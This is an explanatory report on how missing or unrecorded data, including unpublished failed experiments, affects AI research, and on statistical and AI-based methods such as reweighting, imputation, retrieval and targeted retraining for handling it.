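The study covered only two research questions, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The study also acknowledges that much of AI development may consist of improving well-defined measures rather than answering questions like these. Still, the papers were poor enough that a more neutral reviewer would probably have rejected them too.

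### What the developers measure

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on how the company's researchers use AI agents in their everyday work. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Success rates had generally risen since January, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities.

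OpenAI doesn't attribute these limits to missing information either. It expects progress to depend increasingly on computing power and on the tasks that are hardest to automate. At Anthropic, the limiting step is now human review of the code that Claude writes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI's count of human interventions doesn't show whether each one happened because the agent lacked a fact, the agent made a mistake, or the researcher changed their mind.

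OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes from the success rates. Suppose that 60 of 100 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 20 are uncertain. The reported rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. If researchers tend to abandon failing sessions without comment, the true rate is probably near the bottom of that range. The rise over time could still be real if the share of uncertain tasks and the reasons for the uncertainty didn't change much.

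Unreported failures cause a similar problem when developers make public claims about their systems. Kirgis and colleagues point out that generating a paper costs little, so a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances. The developers of AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Because the other two are on record, readers can see that the success rate was one in three. If they had heard only about the successful paper, they could have concluded almost nothing about the system's reliability.

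### Unrecorded failures and unwritten know-how

Unreported failures could also hold back the research itself. Journals mostly publish experiments that worked. A model that has seen only successes can't learn which conditions lead to failure, because predicting success every time fits its training data perfectly. This problem is more serious than that of the laboratory that ran 100 experiments and recorded only a few of its failures.

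Chemists have shown that failed experiments can be useful training data. In *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*, Raccuglia, Elbert and colleagues (2016) trained a conventional machine-learning model on both successful and unsuccessful attempts to grow a type of crystal, many of the failures taken from their laboratory's archived notebooks. They then used the model to choose conditions for ingredients that nobody had tried. Those conditions worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions the chemists chose by intuition.

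The result is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how much the failed experiments helped the model, because the people it was compared with also had years of experience with failures. The chemistry was also narrow enough that a few properties of the ingredients could describe each attempt. In AI research, an experiment may fail because of a bug, a poor setting or a bad idea, and a note that it "didn't work" doesn't identify the cause.

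AI agents could in principle keep better records than people do, since they can log every run with little effort. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested kept research logs and readily reported negative results. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. But many of the negative results came from tests too small to justify them. Suppose that 20 out of 100 ideas are good, and that a quick test detects a good idea 30% of the time and never approves a bad one. The log will then list 94 failures, including 14 of the 20 good ideas, and a later system that trusts the log will avoid those 14.

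Experienced researchers have a sense of when a dataset is too small to be convincing or when to abandon a project, but they seldom write it down. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents were weak in these same areas, so a lack of examples of such decisions in the training data may have contributed. But the agents would behave the same way if they had seen plenty of examples in training without learning to act on them, and Kirgis and colleagues don't claim to know which explanation is correct.

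Unwritten know-how also seems to be less of an obstacle for some work. OpenAI's researchers say that coding agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's internal systems. Fewer people now attend the sessions where specialists help colleagues fix broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Public text presumably contains little about those systems, so the agents must get most of what they need from the code, error messages and documents available during the task, including at least some of what people used to learn by asking colleagues.

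Troubleshooting gives quick feedback because the experiment either runs or it doesn't, but judging whether a research direction is worth another month of work gives almost none. None of these studies compared agents given a laboratory's full history of failed projects, including the reasons for abandoning them, with agents given only the published papers. That comparison could show whether missing records make agents worse at judging research directions.

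## Methods for handling missing data and how well they work

A laboratory that recorded all 40 of its successes but only 10 of its 60 failures could try to correct for the missing records afterwards. Statisticians have several methods for this, and AI developers have added others, such as letting a model search for missing information or training it further on questions it gets wrong. Each method depends on an assumption about what is missing, and the recorded data usually can't confirm that assumption.

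### Dropping, reweighting and filling in

The simplest method is to drop every incomplete record. If the data are missing completely at random, averages over the remaining records are unbiased, but this can discard much of the data. In a table with 20 columns, each blank 5% of the time independently of the others, only about 36% of the rows are complete. If the chance that a value is missing depends on the data, dropping the incomplete rows can also bias the result.

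Reweighting counts each recorded case as 1/π cases, where π is the probability that the case would be recorded. In the laboratory, the 40 successes count once each and the 10 recorded failures count six times each. This gives 40 successes and 60 failures, which restores the true success rate of 40%.

This works only if the analyst knows the recording rate, which isn't in the notebook. An analyst who believes the staff record one failure in three will estimate a success rate of 57%, and one who believes they record one in ten will estimate 29%. Chance also matters more than usual, because 10 recorded failures represent 60. If the staff had written down 7 or 13 failures, the same weights would have given 49% or 34%. If they never write down failures that damage the equipment, weighting can't account for those failures because there are no records to multiply.

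Imputation often fills each blank with a single best guess based on the other columns. *Predicting missing values* (Van Buuren, 2026) shows how this affects simulated data in which half the values of one variable are missing completely at random and the other variables predict it only weakly.

| | Complete data | Best guess | Best guess plus random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases above the true top-tenth threshold | 10.0% | 5.4% | 10.1% |
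| Standard deviation | 1.04 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| Correlation with another variable | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Mean squared error of the filled-in values | – | 0.40 | 0.80 |

A best guess is an average over similar cases, so it is rarely extreme. If the variable were blood pressure, a health service that filled in missing readings this way would underestimate the number of people with very high readings by almost half. The bias was much smaller when the other variables were good predictors, with 9.1% of cases above the threshold. Adding random noise makes each filled-in value less accurate but gives the population the right spread, so a developer who compares imputation methods by their average error would choose the wrong one for estimating how many people have extreme values.

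A single random fill still treats guesses as if they were observations. Multiple imputation, which Rubin developed, fills in the table several times with different random draws, analyses each version, and adds the disagreement between versions to the uncertainty. With *m* versions, the variance of the combined estimate is

*T* = *W* + (1 + 1/*m*)*B*

where *W* is the average variance within a version and *B* is the variance between their estimates. Suppose five versions put a success rate at 38%, 39%, 40%, 41% and 42%, each with a standard error of 3 points. Then *W* is 9, *B* is 2.5 and *T* is 12, so the combined estimate is 40% with a standard error of about 3.5 points.

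The usual form of multiple imputation assumes that the data are missing at random, so it wouldn't correct the laboratory's 80%. An analyst can build in a different assumption about the missing results, but has to get that assumption from outside the data.

### Why crude filling can be good enough for prediction

Very crude imputation is sometimes good enough for predicting an outcome, because the prediction rule only has to work on future records, whereas estimating how common something is requires the right distribution of values.

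Suppose 30% of loan applicants leave their income blank, and a lender fills in £30,000 for all of them. The average income in the table will probably be wrong. But few people earn exactly £30,000, so a flexible model can learn that this figure means "left blank" and predict that these applicants will default at the same rate as past applicants who left it blank. This works even if people with low incomes are more likely to leave the question blank, because that rate already reflects this.

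*What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible model trained on filled-in records predicts as well as the recorded information allows, for every missingness mechanism and almost every way of filling in the blanks. The proof relies on the model almost always being able to detect which values were missing. With three variables, for example, complete records are spread through the whole space, while records with the same variable filled in all lie on one surface, and the surfaces for different variables hardly overlap.

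The rule may be hard to learn from real datasets, which are limited. With 30 variables there are more than a billion possible combinations of blanks, and each may need its own rule. Filling in the blanks with the best possible guesses doesn't remove this difficulty. For example, the rest of a patient's record may suggest that a missing blood sugar reading is equally likely to be dangerously low or dangerously high. The average of the two may be a normal reading, so a model that applied its usual rule to the average would detect no danger.

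Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, measured how much predictions improve when missing values are imputed (filled in) more accurately. They deleted 20% or 50% of the values in 19 datasets completely at random, then combined four imputation methods with three predictive models. They measured accuracy by R², the share of variation that a prediction explains. Improvements in imputation R² typically raised the R² of the final predictions by a tenth as much or less. For XGBoost, the strongest of the three models, raising imputation R² by 0.3 would raise prediction R² by less than 0.01.

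It also helped to add a missingness indicator, a column that marks which values were blank, even though the blanks in this experiment carried no information about the outcome. Le Morvan and Varoquaux think the indicator makes it easier for a model to apply a different rule to filled-in values. When they scrambled which variables the indicators referred to, the benefit disappeared.

In another version, high values were more likely to be missing. Better imputation helped less, and without the indicator it made two of the three models worse on average. This is probably because a model can recognise a column's average as a filled-in value, but can't distinguish a realistic guess from a real measurement.

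### When the pattern of missing values changes

A model that learns from which values are missing can make errors when that pattern changes. For example, if a hospital stops running a test at night, a model that has learned to treat a missing test as a good sign may underestimate the risk for every night patient.

*Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) calls this "missingness shift" and warns that it can cancel the benefit of using the pattern. Developers can cause it by filling gaps in the training data with measurements that users won't have. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) describes models trained to avoid relying on values likely to be missing, but these can also perform worse when the values missing in use differ from those missing in training.

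Developers need to decide early how users will handle missing values. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) used simulations and a real example to study clinical prediction models. It found that many common combinations of missing-data methods for building, testing and using a model give biased or unnecessarily poor predictions. For example, if developers test a model after filling in missing values with information unavailable at the bedside, they may overestimate how well it will work there.

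### Pretrained models as imputers

Most imputation methods learn only from the table they are filling in, but a pretrained model can also use what it learned from other data. In *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*, Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026) compared five language models with six other methods on 29 datasets. They removed up to 20% of the values, sometimes at random and sometimes so that high values were more likely to be missing. Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the other methods on well-known public datasets, but MICE, an established statistical method, did better than the language models on artificial tables.

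The language models may have done well by using what the columns mean. A model that has learned how age and blood pressure are related can make a sensible guess even from a small table. But the tables themselves may also have been in their training data. Mangussi and colleagues found the 20 public datasets by asking Gemini to suggest some, reasoning that it would probably suggest datasets it was trained on. The artificial tables were unfamiliar and also had no real-world meaning, so comparing results on the two groups can't separate these explanations. A better test would use new tables about familiar subjects.

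General knowledge could in principle help when data are missing not at random. If high earners refuse to state their incomes, a model trained on national income statistics might detect that the recorded incomes are too low. But this works only if the people in the table are representative of the country. A table of a discount shop's customers may contain mostly low incomes because few high earners shop there.

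In *One Pipeline, Many Transformers*, Feitelberg, Saha and colleagues (2025) trained a different kind of model, TabImpute, on about 1.2 million artificial tables with blanks. They trained the default version on values missing completely at random and specialised versions on other patterns, then tested them on 42 real datasets. The next table shows the average error in standard deviations. For values missing completely at random, filling each blank with its column's average would give an error of about 1.

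| Pattern in the test | Default version | Version trained on self-masked values | Version trained on censored values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | 0.82 | 1.14 | 2.26 |
| Self-masked (a value's size affects whether it is missing) | 2.18 | 1.72 | 3.59 |
| Censored (readings outside a sensor's range are missing) | 4.18 | 3.02 | 3.76 |

The default version had the lowest average error of the general-purpose methods in the comparison, although its developers also designed the benchmark. Values missing not at random weren't always hard to fill in. The default version's error was below 1 on five of the nine patterns of this kind, but above 2 on the other four because the missing values were unlike the recorded ones.

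Training on the right pattern helped with self-masked values, but assuming the wrong pattern increased error. When values were missing completely at random, the version for censored values had almost three times the default version's error. It did worse than the version for self-masked values even on censored values, where the paper's text describes it as the best. Users therefore need to choose a version based on what they know about how the data were collected.

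### Retrieval

The information a language model lacks is more often a fact than a number in a table. Retrieval software can supply missing facts by searching a collection of documents and adding relevant passages to the prompt. It helps most with arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out and may not remember, and less with missing skills, such as planning an experiment in an unfamiliar field.

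Retrieval supplies enough information only if somebody has written the fact down, the search finds it, and the passage includes everything the answer depends on. Suppose the fact is written down for 90% of questions, the search finds it for 80% of those, and the passage is complete for 90% of the questions where the search succeeds. The system then has enough information for only about 65% of questions, and has to recognise that it lacks enough for the other 35%.

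A retrieved passage that lacks the needed information may be harder to detect than a failed search. Suppose a doctor asks for a child's dose of a new drug, and the search returns a label that gives only the adult dose. The label is accurate and about the right drug, so a model may scale the dose down by weight, which is unsafe for some drugs. Instructing the model to keep to the text may help, as it did in Mohammadi's small study. A system can also search again or ask the user, but only if it detects that information is missing.

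The collection has its own missingness mechanism too. Journals publish few failed experiments, for example, and better search software won't find the unpublished ones.

### Training on a model's failures

Developers can also test a model, find out what it gets wrong, and train it further on those subjects. *YuLan* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt, in which the final stage of pretraining, covering 180 billion tokens, was meant to find and fill gaps in a model's rare knowledge. That stage also changed the mix of languages, so better scores afterwards wouldn't show that the targeting worked.

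Fonseka and Jha (2026) ran a more detailed test in *Repair Before Reinforce*. They used software to extract about 6,000 facts on diabetes and a similar number on gastroparesis, a disorder in which the stomach empties too slowly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on a multiple-choice question about every fact, then tested it with a different question about each. In four versions of this experiment, the models answered 96% to 98% of the test questions correctly. At 97% accuracy, a model would get all five facts in a chain right only about 86% of the time if its errors were independent.

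A wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model lacks the fact. A language model judged 243 wrong answers from one gastroparesis model and attributed 140 to missing knowledge and 16 to invalid facts, which leaves 87 due to flawed questions. Fonseka and Jha wrote new questions about the facts a model lacked, trained it on them, and tested it again. This sometimes made the model forget facts it had known, so they tracked new errors and trained it on those too. After nine or ten rounds, all four models scored 100%.

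That score is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers had removed 96 of the 6,018 facts from the gastroparesis model's test, including 47 that a second judge considered valid but the model had repeatedly failed to learn. The original training data had also included every fact, so the repair helped the model learn facts it had already been given rather than supplying missing ones. It seems to have worked mainly by presenting the facts in more ways.

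The next stage produced the more useful result. Fonseka and Jha trained the repaired and unrepaired models with reinforcement learning on questions that required one or two facts, then tested them on questions that required three to five. The table shows the gastroparesis model's accuracy on some of the five-fact questions.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Without repair | 90.2% | 90.6% |
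| With repair | 90.6% | 93.4% |

In their main comparisons, reinforcement learning added 1.3 to 3.3 points after repair and 0.1 to 1.2 points without it. This fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning works better when a model already has the necessary pieces. But the repaired models also had more training, and no model received the same amount of extra training on randomly chosen facts, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from targeting the failures. Language models also wrote and checked the questions, so the results may not hold for questions from doctors.

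Targeted repair also needs a list of what the model should know. If the extraction software misses a fact, nobody writes a question about it, so the model can score 100% without knowing it.

### Gaps that nobody has listed

Gaps in the data are hardest to handle when no blank cell or wrong answer reveals them, as when no record names a particular disease.

Sensitivity analysis tests how much a conclusion depends on an assumption. Suppose the laboratory wants to know whether its new method is better than an old one that succeeds 50% of the time. If the staff record every success but only a share *f* of the failures, the 10 recorded failures represent 10/*f* actual ones. The new method is worse than the old one if *f* is below a quarter, because the failures then outnumber the 40 successes. The laboratory can't determine *f* from the notebook, but it can ask whether the staff might skip more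 than three in four failures. Unlike the worst-case bounds, this calculation doesn't require the total number of experiments.

This method requires someone to suspect that failures are missing. If the staff also tried the new method only on easy samples, changing *f* will not expose the problem. An analyst can add a second assumption about the samples, but only if they think of that possibility.

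Testing a system on a new population can reveal a problem that nobody suspected, as it did with Epic's first sepsis model, although the Michigan study couldn't show how much of that problem came from the training data. But a new population can have the same gaps as the old one. The five text collections that Kandpal and colleagues compared had largely the same gaps.

Rare cases may not appear in the test. If a system fails on one case in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random cases has about a 90% chance of including none of these failures. The recorded outcomes may also have gaps, as they did in the sepsis studies.

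New data is more informative if it isn't recorded as selectively as the old data. Suppose an outsider watches the laboratory's next 20 experiments and records every result. If 8 succeed, the estimated success rate is 40%, with a standard 95% interval from about 19% to 61%. The interval is wide, but it excludes the 80% rate that 5,000 selectively recorded results would seem to confirm.

AI developers often save money by collecting data only where a model is uncertain. This can miss the most serious gaps, because a model may be confident about things it has never learned. Developers should therefore choose some of the new cases at random.

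Developers can also search for failures deliberately. The program that learned to beat KataGo found a weakness that no one had described in advance, but the rules of Go showed whether each attack had worked. A search for wrong diagnoses needs another way to check which ones are wrong, and finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

Following up on a system's decisions can provide that information. Suppose the system that doesn't know about disease C treats all 180 patients with a rash for A, and the treatment cures A but neither B nor C. The system expects 120 patients to recover, but only 60 do. The clinic will notice the difference only if it checks whether its patients recover. The difference suggests that the system is missing something, although the treatment might just be less effective than expected. Someone still has to think of a third disease and find a way to test for it.
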